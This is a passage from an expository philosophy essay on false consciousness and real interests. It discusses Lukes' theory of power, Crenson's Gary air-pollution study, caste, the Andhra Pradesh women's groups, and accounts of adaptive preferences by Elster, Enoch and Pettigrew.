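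Crenson tested these ideas on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept silent about it. Cities concerned with business development also tended to ignore it, contrary to the pluralist expectation that issues rise and fall independently. A strong party organisation usually held the issue back, since clean air benefits everybody a little and gives party leaders few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, which Crenson attributed to the party's wish to gain influence with industry. Gary does not fit this last finding well, because it had both a powerful company and a strong party but still acted thirteen years later than its neighbour.

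In a note, Lukes concedes that the correlations are rather low. The highest is 0.61, and most are between 0.20 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 means one factor accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in the other, so most of the difference between cities remained unexplained. The political scientist Kenneth Newton suggested in 1972 that some forms of city government may simply be badly suited to dealing with air pollution.

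Lukes thinks that Crenson meets both burdens. People would surely rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago shows what similar people did without a single dominant company. The mechanism was US Steel's reputation and evasiveness. But Lukes adds the proviso that clean air must not put people out of work, which matters a great deal in a one-company town. A steelworker who hated the smoke but kept quiet for fear of losing his job may have understood his situation perfectly. In 2005 Lukes answered that such a worker's real interest is in having both clean air and work, which would require national pollution controls so that no city lost out. That seems right, but it means the worker had bad options, which doesn't imply that he had false beliefs.

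Lukes places Crenson's study on the border between the second and third dimensions. Crenson uses Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecisions, but he applies it to US Steel's inaction as well as to people's decisions, and he attributes power to the company as an institution. He also argues that keeping issues out of local politics may "stunt the political consciousness of the local public", so that people never turn vague discontent into a demand. Only this last claim clearly belongs to the third dimension, and Crenson has the least evidence for it. His 51-city comparison relies on what political leaders told him, and the activists in Gary knew exactly what they wanted. The study is good evidence that a company can keep an issue out of politics by doing nothing, but it doesn't show that US Steel changed what residents believed or wanted.

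### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Hardly anybody disputes that people would rather breathe clean air, but it is much harder to say what they would want in place of a whole social order that they seem to accept. Lukes asks whether it is ethnocentric to assume that victims of inequality would strive for equality if nobody had power over them. He thinks one can still find indirect evidence of what they would want, though it will never be conclusive.

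Lukes suggests looking at "abnormal times", when control relaxes. The idea comes from Gramsci, who remarked that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. But the revolutionaries also closed churches and persecuted priests, so people may have stayed away because of the new power rather than because they were free of the old one. Lukes gives his own example in a single sentence, inviting the reader to consider how Czechs reacted in 1968. That spring a reforming Communist leadership lifted censorship. Newspapers printed criticism and people formed independent political clubs, until Soviet-led troops invaded in August.

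The reaction of 1968 shows that many people's earlier silence had not been agreement. It is less clear that anybody had shaped their wants. People who start criticising a government within weeks of the censors' departure have probably had the criticisms in mind for years, which would make their silence what Kuran calls preference falsification. Lukes later gave a reason to think so in *When and how is power visible in politics* (Randeria and Lukes 2021), an interview with the social anthropologist Shalini Randeria. He says that he could not find any believers when he visited Eastern Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. He calls these "societies of non-belief", where everybody knew how to behave and could see how power worked. But he was describing the years after the invasion. There may have been more believers before it, and the reaction of 1968 can't show how many.

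A slow change of opinion would be ambiguous too, because new influences might have caused it. Lukes could reply that a sudden change is compatible with one form of third-dimensional power, in which people accept an arrangement because they can't imagine another. Seeing an alternative might quickly change their minds. To tell whether they had instead complied out of fear, one would have to know what they had been saying in private.

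### Caste

How people act in ordinary times is also evidence, because they sometimes get a chance to leave a subordinate position. Lukes cites the sociologist M. N. Srinivas on India's caste system, a hereditary ranking of social groups that everyone in it might seem to accept sincerely. Srinivas found that a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the highest-ranking group, a process he called Sanskritization. It was forbidden in theory but seems to have happened often, usually after the caste had acquired some wealth.

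Lukes anticipates the objection that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. He replies that caste was supposed to be fixed by birth, so the climbers' actions contradicted their society's beliefs. This shows they didn't accept their own place, but they may still have believed that Brahmins deserved more respect than sweepers, which is the belief a critic of caste would most want to explain.

Lukes considers other evidence less ambiguous. He cites a study by A. H. Somjee of an Indian village over five council elections, which found that respect for age, caste cohesion and the importance of family status gradually declined. At various times, large numbers of people from the lowest-ranked group in the caste system, then called Untouchables, also converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism because these religions proclaimed equality. B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism in 1956,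 having declared twenty years earlier that "religion is for men, not men for religion". In a note, Lukes acknowledges that Indian Christians and Muslims kept caste lines among themselves, so not every convert escaped caste.

Lukes takes this evidence to support the claim that people had internalised their low status as a consequence of power. The conversions show that many Untouchables rejected their position once they saw a way out, but not that they had ever accepted it. Ambedkar's followers may have resented caste all their lives. Somjee's village is better evidence, because attitudes there changed gradually as elections gave people a new way of choosing leaders, though it is only one village. By 2005 Lukes was listing caste with slavery and apartheid as openly coercive, and where coercion is open, fear may explain much of the acquiescence, a suspicion on which James Scott built a theory.

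### Inaction, ignorance and groups

A critic who has a counterfactual must also show whose power made the difference. In Gary, US Steel did nothing and, as a result, nothing happened, which Lukes calls a double non-event. He sees no objection in principle to treating inaction as a cause, as long as one can say what the action would have been and what it would have led to. If US Steel had openly fought the activists, the city would have had a public argument about smoke.

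People can also exercise power without knowing it. The hardest case is when they don't know what effect they are having, and Lukes asks whether they could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. But cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anybody suspected that smoking might be harmful.

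Lukes thinks a critic can blame a class or an institution only if its members could have organised to act differently. He was responding to a dispute between two Marxists, Nicos Poulantzas and Ralph Miliband. Poulantzas saw classes and the state as objective structures, and complained that Miliband reduced them to relations between individuals. Lukes argues that if structures determined everything, there would be no place for power, because to say that people have power is to hold them at least partly responsible for what happens. He later gave the example of a city where people on ordinary incomes can't find decent housing. Much of this is the unplanned result of what thousands of buyers, lenders and developers do. But a landlord who discriminates has power, and so do politicians who could improve matters and don't.

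This narrows premise 3 considerably. If nobody could have prevented the illusion that Marx called commodity fetishism, on Lukes' account it is not a product of anyone's power. To show that it is, the critic would have to find people who could have dispelled it and didn't.

Tying power to responsibility works less well for deciding how much weight a preference deserves. Suppose the same advertisement gave two people a taste for cigarettes, one before anybody suspected the danger and one after the companies could have discovered it. By Lukes' test, the companies exercised power only over the second smoker. Yet the two tastes came about in the same way and are equally poor evidence of what is good for the smokers. The companies' fault might still matter for Enoch, who makes authenticity depend on injustice, but it shouldn't matter for someone who gives weight to preferences because they indicate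 what is good for people.

### What Lukes took back in 2005

In the second edition Lukes calls his original definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects". He had defined the exercise of power, whereas power is a capacity that people may never need to use. Power also differs from the resources behind it. In Vietnam, for example, the United States had military superiority but could not achieve its aims.

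Power over others need not harm them. Teachers, parents and orchestra conductors all have it, and they often use it to benefit the people under them. Lukes concluded that his real subject had been domination, and he borrowed from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza the idea that dominated people are less free to live as their own "nature and judgment dictate". A critic who alleges domination must therefore show more than that somebody shaped a person's wants, since good teachers do that too.

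In his 1974 essay, Lukes also treated each person as having a single set of interests. But a steelworker in Gary has an interest in his lungs and another in his wages, and he may damage his lungs by keeping quiet to protect his wages. So a critic who relies on premise 2 has to say which interest the arrangement harms, and why that harm outweighs what the person gets in return.

Lukes now asked why people willingly comply with domination, and he took a list of possible answers from the sociologist Charles Tilly. People may be resisting in secret. They may be getting something in return, or pursuing other things they value, such as esteem. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to rebel. They may also be unaware of their true interests, and only this answer concerns the third dimension. Tilly's last answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agreed. Compliance alone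 is therefore very weak evidence of false consciousness.

Lukes kept the phrase "false consciousness" but used it for the effect of a "power to mislead". This power includes censorship and disinformation, and subtler practices such as treating adults like children so that they don't trust their own judgment, or presenting things as natural when they could be different. Lukes' version is an improvement because it directs researchers to what the misleaders do, and censors and publicists often leave records. Researchers still have to show that people were told something misleading and believed it.

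Lukes insists, against Marcuse, that this power to mislead is always partial. It affects particular areas of life, and people can consent to power while resenting how others use it. He quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo on women who diet or have cosmetic surgery. Many of them know what their culture is doing to them, and that their happiness and income may depend on going along with it. The mouthwash buyer whose colleagues expect minty breath is in a similar position. If the power to mislead is always partial, then a critic who shows that it has distorted one of a person's preferences still has to make the case separately for each of the others.

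Daniel Little objects in *Lukes on power* (Little 2010) that the "dimensions" are more like tools in a toolkit, and that Lukes' book says very little about the social mechanisms that let one group use them on another. This is fair to the 1974 essay, which borrows its one detailed mechanism from Crenson. The 2005 chapters contain more, including Mill's account of how education and dependence on husbands taught Victorian women to be submissive. Lukes also quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who pointed out that values don't pass from one generation to the next by inertia, since somebody has to teach, bribe and punish the young. But Lukes only describes these mechanisms, and doesn't test them with a comparison like the one between Gary and East Chicago. Jon Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately produce such states of mind at all. Lukes replied, among other things, that the shaping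 need not be deliberate.

### The editions of 2021 and 2026

The third edition, *Power* (Lukes 2021), has two more chapters, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension", which develop the theory and add empirical cases. In his interview with Randeria, Lukes says the new material includes a discussion of Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, in which she argues that corporations extract information from people and use it to manipulate them as consumers. Lukes finds the book compelling but calls it a long lament for the sovereign consumer, who he thinks never existed. He also wants more attention to political uses of the same techniques.

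Another addition is a section on Czechoslovakia under communism. In 1974 Lukes had used the Czechs to show how one might detect hidden power. Randeria and Lukes discuss the case as an example of power that everybody could see, though Lukes thinks there was some third-dimensional power as well.

Lukes also talks in the interview about a "power of distraction", by which digital media keep people from what they would otherwise care about. This doesn't fit the four premises easily. A tenant who is angry about her rent might spend every evening on her phone and never get round to the tenants' meeting. She has no false belief about the rent, and she hasn't come to prefer paying more. If asked, she would say what she wants, and there would be no reason to discount her answer.

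A further edition, *Power* (Lukes 2026), came out in March 2026 in its publisher's Revelations series. It includes the text of the earlier editions and a new introduction in which Lukes discusses the power debate in today's world.

Lukes and the political scientist Keith Dowding have argued about why dominated people seem to acquiesce willingly. Dowding appeals to luck, by which he means that some groups get what they want because other people happen to think and act in ways that suit them. In a 2021 reply, Lukes says power is the more likely explanation, since it can work through inaction, in ways nobody considers, and across generations.

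A false consciousness argument works only if Lukes is right about this in the case at hand, because premise 3 is false if the powerful are merely lucky. Suppose employers profit from a widespread belief that poverty comes from idleness. If they paid for new schoolbooks every time the belief began to fade, and the schoolbooks revived it, they were more than lucky. If they could have done this but never needed to, they had power in the sense Lukes adopted in 2005. But a capacity they never used did not produce the belief, so premise 3 would still be false.

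## Real interests and how they could be identified

A woman fetches her family's drinking water from a dirty pond every morning and says she has no complaint. To establish premise 2, a critic has to show that this arrangement works against her interests, which requires an account of interests based on more than what she says.

### Preferences, informed preferences and needs

On the simplest account, a person's interests are whatever she actually prefers. This account rests on Jeremy Bentham's view that everyone is the best judge of their own interests. It can cover what Lukes calls covert preferences, such as a complaint about the pond that she shares only with her sister. But it implies that she cannot be mistaken about her interests. If she has no complaint even in private, then on this account the pond is not against her interests, even if it makes her very ill.

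Idealised accounts identify her interests with what she would want under better conditions, such as knowing more or being freer to choose. Leiter finds these the most plausible desire-based accounts. The political theorist William Connolly proposed one in *On 'Interests' in Politics* (1972). In his account, a policy is more in a person's interest than another if he would choose its results for himself after experiencing the results of both. By this test the woman is mistaken if she would prefer the tap after living with each. She may never get the chance to compare them, so she could be mistaken all her life.

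On objective accounts, a person's desires are at most evidence of her interests. Some philosophers list the activities, accomplishments or capacities that make a life go well, which Derek Parfit called an objective list. Leiter says they usually justify an item by intuition or by calling it self-evident, which will not persuade anyone whose intuitions differ. Marx appealed to human nature instead. As a young man, he held that people's interests lie in fully realising their natural capacities. Leiter thinks Marx left his main arguments for this view unpublished because they were useless in politics, since no capitalist would give up capitalism on learning that it stunted people. In his later work, Marx assumed less about human nature, mainly that people need food, rest and creative work.

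The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum ask what people are able to do and to be, which they call capabilities. Someone fasting in a well-stocked house and someone with no food both go hungry, but only the first has the capability to eat well. Nussbaum thinks people from very different cultures could agree on a list of central capabilities, because these capabilities matter whatever else a person pursues. Sen, borrowing from Adam Smith, counts being able to appear in public without shame as a capability. What that takes depends a good deal on where a person lives, so even an objective list leaves room for local custom.

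People can also knowingly prefer what is bad for them. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes prefers a life he thinks is worse. Lukes allows for this by distinguishing welfare, the conditions people need for any life they would find satisfactory, from well-being, the content of a worthwhile life. The smoker harms his welfare by damaging his lungs, and his well-being by living in a way he disapproves of.

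### Polsby's objection

In 1963 Polsby objected to analysts who claim to know a class's interests better than its members do. In his view, if workers disagree about a new tax, their interests conflict, and if workers and owners both support it, they have a common interest. He wrote that to maintain the opposite "seems perverse". An analyst who may assign "real" interests can accuse workers of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, so nothing they do could prove him wrong. In 1949 the sociologist Theodor Geiger had been harsher about the true interests that Marx assigned to the proletariat, writing that "religious mania alone speaks here".

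Polsby's objection refutes anyone who treats disagreement as proof of delusion. But his own view has a similar fault, because no evidence could show that people were wrong about their interests at the time they chose. If whatever workers support is in their interest, then workers who vote to put their pensions into a fraudulent scheme have voted for their interest. When they lose everything and regret it, their regret shows only that their preferences have changed.

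An analyst can meet the objection by saying in advance what would refute the claim. Suppose he thinks a mill's workers would be better off with a ten-hour day for slightly less pay, but they vote to keep the twelve-hour day. He might predict that workers at a nearby mill who have tried both will not want to go back to twelve hours. If they do, he was wrong.

### Relative autonomy and Benton's objections

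Lukes wanted an empirical test of this kind in 1974. Suppose A wants something for B that B rejects but that is really in B's interests. Letting A decide what those interests are seems to give A a "paternalist licence for tyranny". So Lukes insisted that the decision is "not up to A, but to B", choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and above all independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. In a note he admitted that he owed readers a sustained discussion of what autonomy is and referred them to an earlier book.

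Suppose the council buys the damp houses that the tenants never complain about, gives the tenants secure leases and lets them vote on whether to pay a little more rent for dry walls. Their vote would be good evidence of what they want when the landlord has no power over them.

The sociologist Ted Benton raised several objections in 1981. Usually no such vote has taken place, so an observer has to say how the tenants would vote under conditions that do not hold and perhaps never will. However well-meaning the observer is, Benton wrote, "this is still other-ascription of interests, and not self-ascription."

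Benton also asked how anyone could know when A's power had been reduced enough. The tenants might keep deferring to the landlord for years after he had sold his property, and the councillors who replaced him might be pressuring them too. It is also unclear why relative autonomy should be the condition that matters, since an observer could just as well ask what the tenants would want if they were more devout or more afraid of debt. The observer chooses the conditions, and that choice may determine which interests are identified as real.

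Benton's last objection was that if the critic has to imagine the tenants growing up in a radically different society, they may no longer be the same people. Alan Bradshaw, the first critic of Lukes' essay to publish, had a related worry in 1976, that this sort of reasoning leads towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". People learn most of what they want from others, so it is hard to say what anyone would want there.

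In 2005 Lukes replied that a critic needs a standpoint outside the beliefs of the people concerned, because anyone who says that power has shaped those beliefs is already judging them by some other standard. Rosen likewise holds that talk of ideology always contrasts the consciousness people have with the one a theorist thinks they ought to have. They are right that critics need an outside standard, but this doesn't show that critics have a good one.

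It may not be necessary to decide exactly how much power must be removed to identify real interests. If the tenants ask for repairs as soon as the landlord's agent leaves the room, ask again when they have secure leases, and still ask when they own the houses, the exact amount doesn't matter. There is also little doubt that a tenant is the same person after she gets a secure lease.

There is much more doubt about the hungry wife in Enoch's example, who learned in childhood whose hunger mattered. To remove that influence, one has to imagine a different childhood. Lukes quotes Mill, who called it presumption to decide what women are by nature and thought people could have learned something about it only from a society in which men did not control women. Relative autonomy therefore works best as a test for power that is recent and narrow, and worst for power that begins in early childhood, where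 the third dimension would be hardest to detect by any other means.

Another critic, David West, tried to avoid relying on the observer's verdict. The website Social Theory Applied quotes his proposal that A has power over B when A intrudes on the way B forms her interests. People can then say for themselves what their interests are. But a landlord could meddle in how his tenants form their wishes and leave them no worse off, so West's definition does not support premise 2. A critic who adopted it would have to base the argument on how the preference arose, much as Enoch does.

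### The women's groups in Andhra Pradesh

Lukes later wrote that he might have supported his 1974 answer by citing women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women she met in the desert area outside Mahabubnagar. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way to live, and did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. After the programme, they protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food.

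It is easy to show that the women's old conditions were bad for them. A doctor could have established by weighing them that they were malnourished before the programme came, whatever they thought. Nussbaum uses the case in roughly this way, as a clash between entrenched preferences and universal norms of nutrition and health. The women's later demands are further evidence that the old conditions were bad for them. Even their original preferences may not have favoured the dirty water, since nobody had offered them clean water. A mother could want her children to be well, feel no frustration about the pond, and still choose clean water once it was available.

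Benton had also asked how one could rule out pressure from somebody other than A. Lukes agrees that this must be ruled out, and says the evidence from the women's groups is compelling if one can show that no such "third source" was putting pressure on their members. Yet the government had sent a programme to change how the women saw their situation. Ota (2011) describes a programme of this sort, Mahila Samakhya, which a national ministry started in Andhra Pradesh in 1993. It brings poor rural women together in groups to learn and to remove whatever keeps women and girls from getting an education. Its organisers therefore start with a view of what is good for the women.

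But an organiser can influence women without pressuring them. If she explains that flies carry disease, a woman has learned something that she can check and use for her own purposes. If the organiser hints that officials look after villages that protest, the woman may protest just to please the officials. One could tell which had happened by finding out whether the women's demands outlasted the programme, and whether they ever rejected an organiser's suggestion or demanded something that no organiser had thought of.

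Khader (2024), in *New Work on Gender and Development*, notes that "investing in women" has not uniformly made women less deferential to men, although policymakers had hoped it would. This is some evidence that women do not simply adopt the attitudes their sponsors want, but it is weak. Khader attributes the disappointing results partly to policymakers' confusing income with empowerment, and a woman who gets a loan may never have heard anyone criticise deference.

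Lukes quotes Nussbaum as saying that traditions of deference that had once seemed good to women in the groups soon stopped seeming so. This example is more relevant to his argument than the water example, but it is less secure because a medical examination can't show whether deferring to her husband is bad for a woman. A member who now finds deference degrading has lived both ways, which carries some weight under Connolly's test, but she has also learned from the group what to find degrading. A woman who left the group, went back to deferring and felt happier could also claim to have lived both ways.

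### Interests that depend on the explanation

By 2005 Lukes had a different answer to his critics. Since people's interests conflict, he suggested that what counts as "real interests" depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher then has to justify. He saw no reason to believe in a canonical set of interests that would be "the last word on the matter". Przeworski, who wants to explain why workers compromise with capitalists, treats the workers' real interests as material. In a theory of rational choice, the phrase can mean what would be best for a person if she had more options. It can also mean basic capabilities, as when Nussbaum writes about women in northern India who live in seclusion and "just peep out of their houses".

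This is sensible advice for researchers. Benton objected that the observer chooses the standard, but that objection is weaker when the observer admits it and readers can judge how well the resulting explanation works.

Showing that an assumed interest predicts people's behavior doesn't justify discounting their preferences. Suppose a researcher can predict very accurately when unions will settle by assuming that workers care about wages. That is good evidence that workers pursue wages, but it doesn't show that a man who gives up overtime to be with his children is making a mistake. A second researcher, trying to explain absenteeism, might assign him an interest in free time. He would then be acting against his real interests according to the first researcher and in line with them according to the second, and neither would have given his employer or his union any reason to take his wishes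 less seriously.

In *On 'Interests' in Politics*, Connolly called "interests" a central concept that connects explanatory and normative judgment. Lukes used it this way in 1974, when he wrote that saying a policy is in someone's interest gives a prima facie justification for it. But he can't maintain that claim if a person's real interests change with the question the researcher is asking.

Lukes departs from the 2005 answer earlier in the book, where he discusses people who come to accept a demeaning picture of themselves. He says it is hard to see how one could call this domination without some notion of objective interests grounded in a theory of human nature. A critic who wants to discount people's preferences needs a similar account of what is good for them, one that does not depend on what the critic is trying to explain. The critic then has to defend that account with moral argument,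 because explanatory success cannot justify it.

Sometimes, however, the accounts agree, and the critic does not have to choose between them. The women near Mahabubnagar were badly off as judged by their health, by what they wanted once they knew more, and probably by what they had always wanted for their children. Premise 2 is much more secure in such cases than when it depends on one account.

### Clean air and jobs in Gary

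The accounts agree less well about a steelworker in Gary who would rather put up with the smoke than lose his job. He might still prefer the job if he knew exactly what smoke does to lungs. An objective list doesn't settle the matter either, because health and a livelihood both belong on it, and it doesn't specify how much lung disease a year's wages would justify.

Lukes answers that the worker's real interest is in having both clean air and a job, which avoids the choice by adding an option. He quotes Dowding, who wrote that a situation that restricts people's options may be said to work against their "wider interests". But every situation restricts people's options. The steelworker would be even better off with clean air, a job and double pay. If his real interest lies in the best arrangement anyone can imagine, then everything that anybody accepts works against their interests, and premise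 2 is trivially true. The added option must be one that people could have brought about. National pollution controls were such an option, since Congress enacted them in 1970.

Even then there is no preference to discount. If Gary had voted on whether to close the steelworks, the man's vote to keep them open would have deserved its full weight, because that was the better of his two options. But US Steel could not fairly have cited that vote as proof that he accepted the smoke. Finding out whether he wanted national controls would have required asking him about them directly.

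### A believer who refuses treatment

Lukes also mentions fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they think it violates God's will and would damn them eternally. He asks where their real interest lies but does not answer.

Suppose a woman refuses an operation because she believes God forbids it. What she would want if she were better informed depends on what counts as information. If it means the medical facts, she may well refuse again, since she never doubted that she would die without the operation. If it includes whether God forbids the operation, an atheist will conclude that she would accept it, and a member of her church will conclude that she would refuse. Each has built the answer into the ideal conditions, which was Benton's complaint.

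An objective account of interests need not favour the operation. Lukes says that whatever damages people's health is against their welfare interests, even if they seek it out, but he explains welfare interests as what people need to live lives that are satisfactory by their own standards. By her standards, twenty more years followed by damnation would be a catastrophe. The capabilities approach gives a different result. A hospital that offers her the operation has given her the capability to survive, and in declining to use it she resembles a person who fasts in a well-stocked house.

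That comparison assumes that she is free to accept. She may not be if her pastor has told her that the congregation will shun her children, so someone should ask her again without him in the room. If she still refuses, a critic who thinks she is acting against her interests has to say that she is wrong about God. The critic may be right, in which case she is dying for nothing, but the critic can't show her this the way an organiser could show the women near Mahabubnagar what was in their water. Whether a doctor who was sure she was wrong could operate anyway is a separate question.

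## Adaptive preferences and the authority of what people want

According to premise 4, a preference has less authority if it results from the power of those who gain from an arrangement. Writers with no attachment to Marxism have defended versions of this claim in discussing adaptive preferences, preferences that have narrowed to fit the options people have. The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983).

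### The fox and the grapes

In the fable usually attributed to Aesop, a fox wants some grapes, finds that he can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks the fox unconsciously stops wanting the grapes because wanting what he can't have is uncomfortable. The fox never decides to stop wanting them, and he would probably deny that the height of the vine had anything to do with it.

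Preferences can also change through learning. A fox who has tasted the grapes and found them sour stops wanting them because of something he discovered about them, not because they are out of reach. Bending the branch down would probably show which had happened, since a fox who had learned that the grapes were sour would walk away, while one who had only consoled himself might well eat them.

Elster also sets aside character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He counts the resulting desires as autonomous because people control how they form them. Lukes notes that several critics have argued that it is sensible, even wise, to adjust one's hopes to what is feasible. Elster objects only to adjustments that people neither choose nor notice.

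Enoch adds that settling for second best doesn't by itself make a preference adaptive. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music, so she studies philosophy, but her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference has adapted only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

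People's feelings can adapt while their preferences stay the same. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with colostomy bags. Patients with permanent bags are happier than they had expected, and happier than patients with temporary ones, but they would still rather live without the bag. So a person's contentment doesn't show that she has stopped wanting something better.

Enoch thinks adaptive preferences usually rest on reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the fox has a reason to stop wanting the grapes, but they are as sweet as ever. Enoch does not consider this a serious fault. For people living under oppression, convincing themselves that they want the best option they have may be an important way to survive. He also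 denies that adaptation makes a preference any less one's own. If the philosophy student lets you take her old musical instruments, you are not stealing them, even if she gave them up because her preferences had adapted.

If Enoch is right, adaptation by itself does not support premise 4. A critic also has to show that somebody wronged the person whose preference adapted.

### Whether rulers can produce resignation

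Elster doubted that power had much to do with adaptation. Lukes had suggested in his 1974 essay that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster replies that if Lukes means people are resigned because their resignation benefits the rulers, he is giving a functional explanation and has to specify the feedback. If Lukes means that rulers produce resignation on purpose, Elster finds this implausible, because he considers resignation "essentially" a by-product, a state that nobody can bring about by trying, since the attempt gets in the way. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep, for example, stays awake.

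Lukes admits that the passage is ambiguous, but makes three replies. He sees no reason why manipulation could not produce resignation, though he agrees that a critic needs evidence that it did. He points out that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. He also thinks the functional explanation may be right, since feedback mechanisms may lead subjects to benefit their rulers.

The reply about feedback offers no actual explanation until somebody finds the mechanism. The reply about manipulation is better and can be extended. Trying to produce a state of mind tends to be self-defeating when the person whose mind has to change is aware of the attempt. An insomniac can't make himself sleep by trying, but a mother can sing her baby to sleep. Similarly, a landowner who told his tenants to be resigned would probably make them angry, but he might succeed if he quietly paid for a chapel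 where the preacher praised patience.

### Mill on the education of wives

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill had already argued that men tried to make women submit willingly, and largely succeeded. In his account, the masters of other slaves relied on fear to keep them obedient, but men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience. Each man hoped to have in his wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", so men used the whole of education to produce willing wives. Girls learned from their earliest years that a woman's character should be the opposite of a man's, and that it was both their duty and their nature to live for others.

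Mill thought the lesson took hold because women were attracted to men, and because a wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure and could generally get respect or a place in society only through him. Under these conditions, he thought, it would be a miracle if attracting men had not become the guiding aim of girls' education. Men could then teach women that meekness was part of being attractive.

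This mechanism would work even if Elster were right about by-products, because nobody has to aim at resignation. A mother who wants her daughter to marry well teaches her to be meek, and the daughter becomes resigned as pleasing others becomes a habit. The mother doesn't have to deceive her daughter either, since meekness may really have helped a girl find a husband. Mill called the condition of women one of "bribery and intimidation combined", and a person may take a bribe knowingly.

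Mill didn't think the education worked on everyone. He pointed out that more and more women were protesting in print, the only public outlet open to them. He also observed that people under a long-established power begin by complaining only of its abuse, not of the power itself, and that a wife who complained of ill-treatment was likely to provoke more of it. A wife who objected only to beatings might have accepted her husband's authority, or she might have been asking for as much as she dared.

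### Widows and widowers in Bengal

Amartya Sen's best-known example of adaptation is a health survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lukes reports that 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6 percent of widowers and no widows. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfaction would give the widows' needs too little weight.

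The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out the survey, which is almost certainly the one that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) describes the survey in Singur, West Bengal, as India's first public health survey.

The figures are ambiguous. If "ill" and "indifferent" were separate answers, then about 2.9 percent of the widowers and 2.5 percent of the widows called themselves ill, and nearly the whole gap comes from "indifferent". If the widows really were much sicker, it is still strange that they didn't report more illness. But calling one's health indifferent is close to grumbling, and Lukes mentions in a note that the widows may have been following a rule that women don't complain. In that case they had adapted what they said, but may have known how they felt.

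The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Hindu widowers could usually remarry and widows rarely did, so the men who were still widowers may have been unusually old or sick. Comparing widows and widowers of the same age, with a doctor examining each, would be much more convincing.

Few studies have tested Sen's broader view that deprived people under-report illness. *Morbidity in India since 1944* found only one published article that examined it with Indian household data (Subramanian and colleagues, 2009), and contrasts its findings with Sen's hypothesis.

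Even on Sen's reading, the survey doesn't show that the widows wanted too little, because it recorded what they said about their health rather than what they wanted. A widow who says that her health is fine might still gladly see a doctor if one came to the village. Sen needs the example only as a warning against using people's complaints to measure how they are doing.

### Enoch's condition

Enoch holds that a choice lacks the value of self-authorship if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped the preference behind it "in the appropriate way". This qualification excludes cases like the kidnapped pianist. An injustice to someone else doesn't normally count, but an injustice to the person herself does, even if other considerations justified it overall.

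Enoch illustrates this by changing the fable. In his version, the fox had a right to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop put them out of reach because he needed the story. If the fox then stops wanting them, Enoch says, his new preference is not fully autonomous. Enoch finds no such fault in the original fable, because no one wronged the fox, even though exactly the same thing may have happened in the fox's mind in both versions.

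This differs greatly from Elster's approach, which focused on what happens in the mind. If preferences have authority because people should run their own lives, Aesop's guilt matters, but it doesn't affect how strongly the fox's new preference counts as evidence of what is good for him.

Enoch considers a rival account, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work, in which a desire is a person's own if it fits with what she wants to want. A smoker's craving fails this test if he hates having it. But the hungry wife may wholeheartedly approve of her sacrifice and want to go on approving of it. Frankfurt's test would then count her preference as fully her own, whereas Enoch thinks the harmony among her desires may only show how deep the oppression goes.

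He does not claim that only injustice weakens a preference's authority. False beliefs and the inner conflict that Frankfurt describes can weaken it too.

### Pettigrew's replies

Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees with Enoch that the history of a preference matters more than its content, but he thinks Enoch's condition discounts too many preferences. He imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time, working with the others becomes one of the most important things in his life, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. It would be odd to call this preference any less his own because oppression shaped it.

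Enoch has an answer to this. He says people can make a preference their own by endorsing it while knowing how they came to have it, and the activist knows why he joined.

Pettigrew's other example is harder for Enoch. In an imaginary society, people think boys are naturally wise, so they never correct them, but they criticise and punish girls who are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with good ones. The society wrongs the women by treating them as inferior, and this treatment shapes what they want. The women may never have thought about where their values came from, so Enoch can't assume they have knowingly endorsed those values. He could say the correction was good parenting and only the reason for it was unjust. But then he needs a clearer account of "the appropriate way" than he gives.

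Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's view is circular. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether its members get what they want, but on Enoch's view the authority of what they want depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and raises both to want exactly what they will get. Neither set of preferences is extreme. If the women's preferences are authoritative, the society looks fair, and if the society is unjust, their preferences are not authoritative. Pettigrew doubts that any fact settles which is true.

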